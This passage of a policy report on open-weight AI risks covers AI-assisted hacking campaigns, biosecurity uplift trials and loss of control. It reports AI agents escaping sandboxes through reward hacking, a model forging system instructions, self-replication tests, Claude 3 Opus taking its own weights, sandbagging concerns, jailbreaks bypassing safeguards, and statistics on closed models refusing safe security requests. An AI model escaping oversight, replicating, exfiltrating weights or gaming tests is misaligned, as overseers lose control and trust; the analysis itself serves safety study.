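Irregular also found that some benchmark scores may partly reflect memory. In a test of finding flaws in open-source software, code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* notes that this did not break the test's rules but leaves it unclear whether the model discovered the flaws or relied on code it had already seen. A model that depends on memory would be less useful against a company's private software. V8's code is also public, so the same doubt might apply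 to ExploitBench, though building a working exploit takes more than remembering a flaw.

The Israeli company A Security avoided this problem in November by generating new web applications with planted flaws, which no model could have trained on. The applications had realistic defences, such as firewalls and limits on how often a visitor could send requests. The company tested GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI by using each to run its own hacking system.

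Infosecurity Magazine reports that V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best closed model, also averaged 86%. Each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 with V4.1 Flash, $10.49 with GLM-5.3 and between $9.54 and $31.85 with the closed models.

The result is striking, but it is easy to read too much into it. Each test environment contained only 14 flaws, so 93% is 13 of them and 86% is 12. A Security tested no Claude model, and its system had already divided the job into 100 leads for the models to follow. The prices exclude other parts of a scan, such as the initial search for leads. V4.1 Flash worked outside its assigned lead more often than the others, which hardly matters to a criminal but could get a hired tester into trouble. It also failed completely in Anthropic's test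 of whether a model could take control of a program, so it seems to be very good value for finding ordinary flaws in websites but much less useful for attacking a well-protected browser.

### Attacks with DeepSeek's models

On 29 October the American security company CrowdStrike described a campaign by a China-linked hacking group it calls Vapor Panda. The group had started using ARTEX, a program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides the work among several agents. Over 11 days, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that ARTEX ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

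CrowdStrike estimated that the group broke into about 140 of its targets, though it had only moderate confidence about many of them, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). It confirmed that the hackers went on to install a backdoor and explore the network at nine of those targets. A person hacking by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could enter more than 1,500.

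In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. Reading that much would cost around $17 at the rate AISI estimated for V4-Pro's runs on its cyber range, and about $1,200 with Opus. Even $1,200 is a small sum for a state-backed group, but low prices matter more when the group attacks hundreds of targets at once.

It is less clear how much the group gained from the weights being public. ARTEX works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Vapor Panda could have rented DeepSeek's model from DeepSeek or another host. In that case, weak safeguards and low prices helped the group more than the ability to download the model did.

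Researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, think those are the main reasons Chinese hackers like DeepSeek's models, along with the freedom to customise them. According to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, they found that state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since handing routine work to AI. As of August, they had not seen an attack that used Kimi K3, which they believed was too expensive for hackers to run. This supports Lambert's point that computing costs limit who can use the largest models, though cheaper models were evidently good enough for these hackers.

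ARTEX is spreading beyond Vapor Panda. Microsoft found that another China-aligned group had used it and, in several cases, had gone from choosing a target to holding a privileged cloud account in under three hours. Google has seen extortion gangs use it since late August. CrowdStrike also linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions, which it thinks were probably the work of one person in China. The program's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate.

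### What an attacker needs besides the model

Vapor Panda's operator supplied a lot of information that the model did not have. To attack a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a directory exported from the body's mail server in 2022, which contained authentication keys that staff had probably never changed. The agents used the keys to read people's email, where they found settings for the internal network. They also needed a network key, which the operator said came from a 2024 email leak. The operator intervened at other points with instructions in Chinese.

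Another group of Chinese-speaking attackers broke by hand into educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, through a compromised database server, and then installed an AI agent. The Russian security company Kaspersky found that the agent took three to four days to help them gain control of administrator accounts. AISI's ranges also start with the attacker already inside, whereas in a real attack a person has to break in first.

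A model also does much better with information about its target. *RangeFactory* (2026) built 1,148 small simulated networks and gave the models one of three levels of information about the attack. With the most information, Kimi K3 completed 55.7% of the attacks, GLM-5.2 41.2% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 36.2%. With the least, GLM-5.2 completed 10.8% and V4-Pro 8.1%. An experienced hacker can supply some of the missing knowledge, so these models probably help skilled attackers more than they help beginners.

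The attacker then has to avoid getting caught. A model that enters 1,500 commands an hour generates a lot of activity that security software can detect. Vapor Panda's operator evidently took this risk seriously, and at one point told the agents to look for Windows machines that were not running CrowdStrike's security software.

Security companies disagree about whether criminals have carried out any attack without a human operator. Sysdig announced in July that it had documented the first completely autonomous ransomware attack, according to Fortune (2026), but a Google researcher said after the CrowdStrike report that there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved. In June, GuidePoint Security reported that its consultant Jason Baker thought many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs found in real attacks weren't very good, although hackers on Russian-language forums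 were already discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals. GLM-5.3 has since been released, and attackers have had several months to improve.

### From crime to a national emergency

Extortion gangs and spies cause a lot of harm without creating what this report calls national danger. Vapor Panda got into a Middle Eastern interior ministry and telephone companies in three countries, but CrowdStrike describes it collecting passwords and mapping networks, not shutting anything down. Stealing a ministry's email is serious, but governments did it to each other long before they had language models.

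To black out a region, an attacker would have to get from an office network into the systems that control power stations, understand that particular equipment, and damage it faster than engineers could respond. Completing The Last Ones does not show that a model can do this, and even Mythos Preview's results come from simulated networks without defenders.

A gang could also endanger a country with less skill, by attacking many weakly defended organisations at once. If one operator can attack 200 organisations in 11 days, a gang could try the same against every hospital in a country. A model that can breach only weakly defended networks might still get into dozens of them, and it would be an emergency if 50 hospitals turned patients away in the same week. The tests of open models fit this kind of attack better than a blackout, since Kimi K3 has already finished a simulated attack on a weakly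 defended company and AI agents have already run many intrusions in parallel. GLM-5.3 makes such an attack more plausible, because a gang that could use it to write exploits would depend less on stolen passwords.

States are the most likely to carry out the harder kind of attack. They have specialists, stolen credentials and time, and they may already have access to strong unreleased models. An open release adds comparatively little to what the largest states can do, but it probably helps smaller states and well-organised gangs more.

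### How open models help defenders

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to solve a hacking challenge during a test. (The section after next explains how the break-in happened.) After the refusals described earlier, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 log entries left by the intrusion.

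The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese models would have stopped an important American company from defending its own network. ORF Middle East criticises closed models more broadly, because their developers limit the most capable versions for cybersecurity to a few hundred approved organisations, and nobody drawing up such a list can know who will be attacked next.

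Refusals like those Hugging Face met are common. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models with requests ranging from analysing a program's security to writing a working exploit for it. Five of the seven closed models refused every unsafe request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. A hospital security team whose safe requests are refused this often has good reason to want a model it can run itself.

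Open models can also help defenders find flaws they need to repair. In *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*, Metz describes how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest for finding weaknesses in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A researcher at the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The Hugging Face case supports having open models for defence, but gives less support for releasing GLM-5.3's full capabilities. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the logs, which doesn't require a model that can break into Chrome. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba have recently tried to reduce their models' offensive abilities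 while improving the defensive ones, but the two can't be separated completely because defenders sometimes need to build an exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Attackers and defenders have different jobs, even if they have the same model. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while the defender has to find that flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get the fix onto every affected machine.

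A programmer who blogs as jyn argues that the real bottleneck is installing the repairs. Updating a critical system may require an in-person visit or a slow rollout to avoid shutting it down. A repaired version of Linux doesn't protect a power grid that still runs Windows Server 2012. Project Glasswing's 10,000 discoveries help only where somebody has installed the repairs.

Publishing a patch can increase the risk to those who install it late, since attackers can study it to find the flaw. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter version of the model, could build a chain of exploits from known flaws for about $20. Finding those flaws might have taken an expert weeks, but a gang with this model could skip that work and look for organisations that had not updated.

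Defenders had four to five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A company like Google can find a flaw in its browser and update most copies within weeks. A small hospital with old equipment and no security staff probably could not have done much in that time. The Greek body that Vapor Panda attacked had apparently not changed its keys in four years. Experts who spoke to Metz expect more attacks soon and think defences will catch up later. That seems plausible for well-maintained software, but organisations that update slowly will remain exposed for longer, and many of them run essential services.

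## Biological weapons: the evidence on open models

Most discussions of global danger from AI eventually turn to biology, because someone who releases a contagious pathogen needs to succeed only once. Infected people then pass it on and carry it across borders. A gang of hackers, by contrast, has to break into twice as many networks to shut down twice as many hospitals. The best AI models now answer difficult laboratory questions better than most specialists, and open models are a few months behind and seldom refuse. It is much less clear that any of them can help an amateur complete the laboratory work. In the largest trial so far, about 5% of novices with AI help finished the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it.

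### From intent to outbreak

An attacker would have to choose a pathogen, obtain it or the materials to make it, produce it in a laboratory, and release it so that it infects people. A mistake at any step can end the attempt.

Language models could help most with reading, planning and solving problems. Experiments frequently fail, often for reasons no textbook mentions. An amateur working in secret can't ask colleagues what went wrong, as a student in a university laboratory can, but could ask a model.

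AI models cannot supply biological samples or laboratory equipment. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. Much of the work also depends on tacit knowledge, such as what healthy cells look like, which people learn by watching and doing and rarely write down.

AI could also help people who already have these skills. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that experts can use AI agents to test and improve far more designs, and that automated laboratories may later do the physical work. The same agents could help somebody remove the safeguards from specialised open-weight biology models, whose developers often rely on filtered training data. AI might therefore let many more people produce a known pathogen, or let a few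 skilled teams make a worse one. The main human trials have tested only whether AI helps novices.

### What the virology tests measure

In 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the questions are meant to be practical and impossible to look up online. Each question has four to ten statements, and test-takers must identify every true one to get it right. Random guessing on a question with six statements would succeed about once in 64 tries.

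*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts in their own fields. Models have continued to improve since then, according to SecureBio's score dashboard.

Refusals can make these scores hard to interpret. On a related test of routine laboratory methods, SecureBio found that an unreleased model scored 56.2%, higher than any leading model that answered more than half the questions. Claude Opus 4 did better on the questions it answered, but it refused most of them. People can train an open model not to refuse, so a test of the released version may understate what they can get from the model.

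In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would give people with basic technical training significant help with weapons. Homeland Security Newswire's *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* summarises the argument of Steven Adler, who had led this kind of testing at OpenAI, that open models would follow, much as DeepSeek's R1 had followed o1. With a lag of four to ten months, an open equivalent would have appeared between September 2025 and March 2026.

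An open model that matches Opus 4 in biology has very probably been released. In August 2025, OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss was about level with o3 on one test of laboratory know-how, and open models have improved a great deal since. But Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the danger from Opus 4, so an open model could match Opus 4 and still not give an amateur meaningful help in making a biological weapon.

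### Novices at a keyboard

A model's own score does not show what a person can do with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer computer task each, with or without AI. Those with AI could use several models together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

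The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had scores from experts working without AI on four of the eight sets of tasks, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were evidently not making full use of the models.

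Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so in mid-2025 an amateur hardly needed open weights to get it.

### Novices at the bench

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The participants, most of them undergraduates, worked independently in four-hour sessions, five days a week. All of them could use the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

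The tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it 2.6-fold.

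The partial results lean towards the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got at least that far.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated that it makes a novice only 1.3 times as likely to complete all three core tasks, compared with about 2.7 times if the gains multiplied across tasks (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4).

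### How far good answers predict success at the bench

These two experiments used models of about the same generation. AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks and perhaps 1.4 times as successful at hands-on tasks. The participants and tasks differed, so the exact ratio between these effects means little, but a high score on a virology test is weak evidence that a beginner could do the hands-on work.

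One reason is probably that beginners cannot tell when a model is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI placed their first orders sooner than those without it, but got them right no more often. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which is unsurprising because people learn this kind of work largely by watching.

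The figure of 1.4 could change, because the models date from mid-2025 and the participants had four hours of training in how to use them. A determined attacker could practise for a year. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The work was also easier than a real attack would be because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and did not know which participants had used AI.

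The trial used closed models, but anyone can now download models that are at least as capable in general. Repeating it with GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the refusals removed, would be more informative than another dozen question-and-answer tests.

### GLM-5.2 and other Chinese models

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 in both biology and hacking in 2026. The Next Web reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks. It refused none of them, either the offensive hacking tasks or the "dual-use" biology tasks, which have both medical and harmful applications. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently in the hacking test that SaferAI could not finish it. (The comparison with Claude is for hacking only.)

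Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A slightly weaker model that helps anyone who asks may well be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses. But refusals matter less than capability once someone has downloaded the weights, because removing the refusals takes little effort.

US government testers at CAISI found slightly more caution in the same model. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than American models. Published jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit.

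This probably explains much of the difference from SaferAI's result, because GLM-5.2 reacts to obvious malice and a dual-use task may not contain any. CAISI graded the biology answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so some of the detailed answers may have been wrong.

Other open models do not look much more careful. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates on questions that a model should decline ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model came close to the most cautious models. Safeguards on closed models can also fail. The Next Web reports that testers at FAR.AI bypassed those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 with hundreds of different universal jailbreaks, although Google and xAI can still repair their models.

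*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades AI developers, and its grades are a rough guide to DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In September, Anthropic had the best grade, 73.5. Z.ai scored 59.3, Google 50.9, Alibaba 48.3, Meta 33.9 and DeepSeek 31.6, so the Chinese companies were not uniformly worse than the American ones. Requests for help with weapons make up only one part of the grade, which also covers hacking, manipulation and loss of control.

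Public testing of Moonshot's latest models has concentrated on hacking, including the joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes precautions for K3.1 Pro that also focused on hacking. K3.1 Pro is a stronger general model than GLM-5.2, so unless Moonshot also filtered out biology, it is prudent to assume that K3.1 Pro has at least as much biological knowledge as GLM-5.2.

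### Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if companies published the weights of models above Anthropic's threshold of significant help for amateurs, this would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. The estimate is relative to a world where such models stay closed and well guarded.

That does not mean 100,000 deaths in a typical year. Most of the total comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt takes to have killed around 30 million people:

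**expected deaths per year = added yearly chance of a pandemic × deaths in that pandemic**

Greenblatt put the added chance of a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A chance of exactly 0.1% gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.33%, or one extra pandemic every 300 years. That is a very loose reading of "somewhat more", but Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain and understood experts in the field to hold similar views.

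Much of the uncertainty is about how many at least slightly competent people would try, and Greenblatt gave no number for this. If each had a 1-in-3,000 chance of causing a pandemic that they could not have caused without the model, ten attackers a year would produce Greenblatt's total. The table uses invented inputs to show how expected deaths change with the number of attackers, and if each attacker is ten times less likely to succeed.

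| Capable attackers per year | Expected deaths if each has a 1-in-3,000 chance | Expected deaths if each has a 1-in-30,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth, and the number of attackers may change. Greenblatt worries that a few widely reported attacks could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States. A year without an extra pandemic would not test the estimate, which implies one in only about one year in 300.

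The estimate also applies only to models above the threshold. In 2025 Greenblatt gave perhaps a 35% chance that o3 was above it, if testers drew out its full abilities. That would reduce the expected toll for an open model of o3's ability to about 35,000.

### Why Greenblatt does not campaign against these releases

Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the yearly cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He thought the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights, rather than selling access, were unlikely to be that large.

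Greenblatt does not call for restricting open models, because of a much larger worry about AI systems escaping human control. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Open weights could reduce those deaths by letting researchers outside the AI companies retrain models and study their internal workings, and by letting the public see what AI can do. If a year of open releases cut the expected deaths by one part in 16,000, it would save as many lives as it took. Greenblatt also thinks that fighting the many popular supporters of open models would use up political influence that is better used elsewhere.

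Greenblatt does not endorse the releases and would not campaign for them, because Greenblatt considers their harms more certain than their benefits, and thinks companies should keep any promises to withhold dangerous models. Release would probably do more harm than good once models could speed up AI research considerably, or copy themselves and survive without human help. It would also be harder to defend if models greatly accelerated the development of new biological weapons.

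The benefit to safety research is the weakest part of the argument. One critic replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large open models and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If that is still true, companies could publish the small models and keep the largest closed, with little loss to research. They could also give outside researchers deeper access to closed models. Greenblatt accepts that this would make open weights much less valuable.

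### Failed bioterrorists and rare catastrophes

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is less worried about amateurs with pathogens. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, he points out that the median death toll of the non-state attacks in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero. The list also leaves out people police caught before they released anything. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not scale to mass killing.

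Alexander expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first visible result might be an anthrax letter campaign that kills two people instead of one. Governments would then panic and ban open models long before anyone could wipe out a town. On this view, safety advocates gain little by using their influence to push for a ban now.

The record is evidence that most would-be bioterrorists are incompetent, and a reason to favour the lower numbers in the table. But the median is a poor measure of this kind of risk. If 999 attacks in 1,000 kill nobody and one kills 30 million people, the median is zero and the average is 30,000 deaths per attack. We cannot tell from a short list of failures whether the chance of such an attack is one in a thousand or one in a million, and Greenblatt's total depends almost entirely on that chance.

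Alexander considers the strongest counterargument to be that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack after models become slightly helpful but before they become extremely helpful. In that case, no smaller attack would come first as a warning. Alexander thinks it more likely that AI will make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will alarm governments sooner.

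Even after a clear warning, a ban could not recall the models already published, and the best of them might be considerably more capable than the one used for the anthrax letters.

### Attack and defence

In their July letter in favour of open weights, the technology companies said that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Dario Amodei disputed this in Anthropic's reply, with biology as his main example. He fears that sufficiently capable models could let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials. Defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines.

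The comparison with software supports Amodei's view. Google can patch most copies of Chrome within weeks, but a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed worldwide. A better model might shorten the design work, but people would still have to build the factories and persuade others to take the vaccine.

However, quick weaponisation is a danger only if the attacker can do the laboratory work, and Hong's trial suggests that few novices could in 2025. The imbalance is more worrying when the attacker is a trained biologist, who needs less help in the laboratory and can tell good advice from bad. Amodei does not claim to have settled the matter and wants governments to require tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would need to be global, and he thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it has the same interest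 in doing so.

Some defences can work before an outbreak. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A model cannot supply the DNA itself, so this screening works equally well whether or not somebody has removed the model's refusals. It helps much less if some suppliers skip it, and it cannot stop a person who obtains a pathogen in another way.

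Greenblatt thinks much better screening would reduce the risk. He wants companies that publish such models to campaign for it and to filter virology out of the training data. By his figures, a measure that halved the added chance of a pandemic would be worth $50 billion to $500 billion a year. Automated laboratories will need to do similar checks on their customers, because these laboratories could do the hands-on work that most of the novices in Hong's trial failed at.

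## Loss of control over openly released AI

An open-weight model could also cause harm that nobody can stop. In tests published in May 2026, a model small enough to run on one data-centre chip broke into a practice server and set up a working copy of itself there in a third of its attempts. The server had no real defences, and keeping a copy running on the open internet would be much harder. But if a model did so, its developer could not switch it off, because the copies would be running on other people's computers.

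### How loss of control differs from misuse

Loss of control means that an AI system keeps acting against people's wishes and nobody can stop it. In the attacks described so far, a person picks the target and can stop the attack at any time. If Vapor Panda's operator had turned off ARTEX, for example, its attacks would have ended.

Loss of control could start with the model's own tendencies. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and the model sometimes learns to complete them in ways its developer did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, writes that OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause of the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents were working in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems. They got out through an internal tool for installing software, which had internet access. They then went on to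 Hugging Face to complete the hacking challenge mentioned earlier, though OpenAI was still able to shut them down afterwards.

Someone could also set a model loose on purpose. In April 2023, an anonymous developer gave an early AI agent called ChaosGPT the goals of destroying humanity and attaining immortality. It did no serious damage, but it showed that somebody was willing to try. If a criminal launches a self-spreading AI program, it is ordinary misuse at first, but it becomes loss of control if the copies keep spreading after the criminal wants them to stop.

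Chinese labs have reported worrying behaviour in their own technical papers. According to Colville, DeepSeek wrote that one of its models reached the code-sharing site GitHub by another route after being denied access, tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems. Alibaba found that GLM-5.3 was more likely than the other models it tested to try to leave a sandbox to look for answers. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got out of a misconfigured test environment, which the American company Frontier Security had built with AISI's free sandbox software, but did not try to break into other companies' websites. None of the labs' papers describes a model breaking through a properly secured sandbox. These incidents look more like cheating on a test than an attempt to escape human control, since a model that leaves a sandbox only to find an answer has no obvious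 reason to continue once it has found it.

### Autonomous replication

Safety researchers most often want to rule out open release for models that are capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, or that can substantially speed up AI research. Autonomous replication and adaptation means that a model can obtain money or computing power, copy itself to new machines, and keep running while people try to stop it.

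AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* divides replication into four steps: obtaining resources, obtaining the weights, copying them onto other computers, and persisting there. One of its tests requires a model to open a cloud-computing account, and another requires it to fake a selfie and a matching identity document. Obtaining the weights may be the hardest step for a closed model because the company guards them, whereas an open model can download its own.

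*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) showed that two open models could copy themselves in 70% of trials. The researchers had given the models access to the target machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026), each model first had to break in by finding a flaw in a website and taking over the server behind it. It then had to transfer the weights and start a copy that answered requests. The closed models tested could not access their own weights, so they copied those of an open Qwen model.

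| Model | Type | Attempts, excluding refusals | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 25 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 36 | 6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 47 | 0% |

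The copies could also make further copies. From a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. If open models lag by four to ten months, as discussed earlier, one should match Opus 4.6 on this test between June and December 2026. GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro may already match it, although each would need a much larger machine to copy itself to.

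The test left out much of what makes replication difficult. Each website had one easily exploited flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and the model could get the passwords once it broke in. Air and colleagues also told the models which server to attack. The researchers think the main obstacle on the real internet would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips, since few servers meet both conditions.

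A model that can replicate may not be inclined to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested inclination by putting 21 models in charge of a computer service under changing demand. It reports that Qwen2.5-72B copied itself in every run and always made more than three copies, while a 7-billion-parameter version made none. DeepSeek's V3 also copied itself every time but exceeded three copies in only 10% of runs. Adding copies is a normal way to handle a busy service, so the excess is more worrying than the copying itself.

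Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own tests, even as models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Researchers can provoke related behaviour, however. In a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and others, Claude 3 Opus took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after being trained on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests.

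Despite these results, replication alone no longer triggers extra safeguards at either Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic dropped it from the relevant thresholds in its policy, and OpenAI moved it to a list of research topics.

### Speeding up AI research

Greenblatt would also set the threshold at models that make algorithmic progress perhaps 1.5 times as fast, so that a year of progress takes eight months. Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a developer get more ability from the same computing power.

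Greenblatt tolerates open models below this line mainly because they benefit safety research and public awareness. But these models also help people outside the big companies build more capable AI, which Greenblatt considers a drawback. A model that greatly accelerates research makes that drawback worse and leaves less time to use any safety findings. A model that can replicate itself could directly add to the risk of takeover.

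Even so, Greenblatt doubts that campaigning against such releases is worthwhile, because companies and governments probably won't want to publish models this capable. They might still publish one by mistake if they underestimate it. One reader of Greenblatt's post worried about a model that deliberately does badly on its developer's tests, gets published, and then starts to replicate. Some companies may also choose to publish such models. Colville reports that Tang Jie of Z.ai, which publishes most of its models, has named superintelligence and AI that improves itself as the company's goals.

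At least one closed developer seems to have reached Greenblatt's threshold. In November, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for at least half of the extra 0.9, it raised the pace by a factor of 1.45 or more. Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to algorithmic progress, though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

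Adding a lag of four to ten months to October 2026 gives a date between February and August 2027 for an open model of similar ability. It could well be later, because Anthropic has not released the models behind the latest gains. A small group with the same weights would get much less out of them than Anthropic does, since it would have far fewer chips for experiments.

Open models already do well on some of the relevant tasks. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.2. The model came second to Claude Opus 4.8 on PostTrainBench, where an AI agent uses one chip to train small models further and improve them. It scored 74.4% on a set of engineering projects that take hours or days, one point behind Opus. On the longest and hardest tasks, such as building a compiler, it scored half as much as Opus.

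Reliability may be a bigger problem than the length of the task. METR has measured few open models, but a comment on *How far behind are open models* gives METR's result for Kimi K2 in November 2025. The model could complete 58-minute tasks half the time, but its success rate reached 80% only for tasks of about 15 minutes. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time gets through ten steps in a row in about 11% of attempts, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes. Newer open models can handle longer tasks, but one that had to support itself for months would face a great many steps.

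Research also takes judgement, which even the best closed models seem to lack. In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) asked models to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This suggests AI is speeding up research mainly by doing work people assign to it.

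### The argument that nobody has a plan

Many safety researchers have treated loss of control as mainly a problem for the largest AI companies. They expect those companies to encounter dangerous behaviour first and report it, so that governments can stop anyone from publishing a similar model. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, critics argued that this view leaves the world without a plan for open models.

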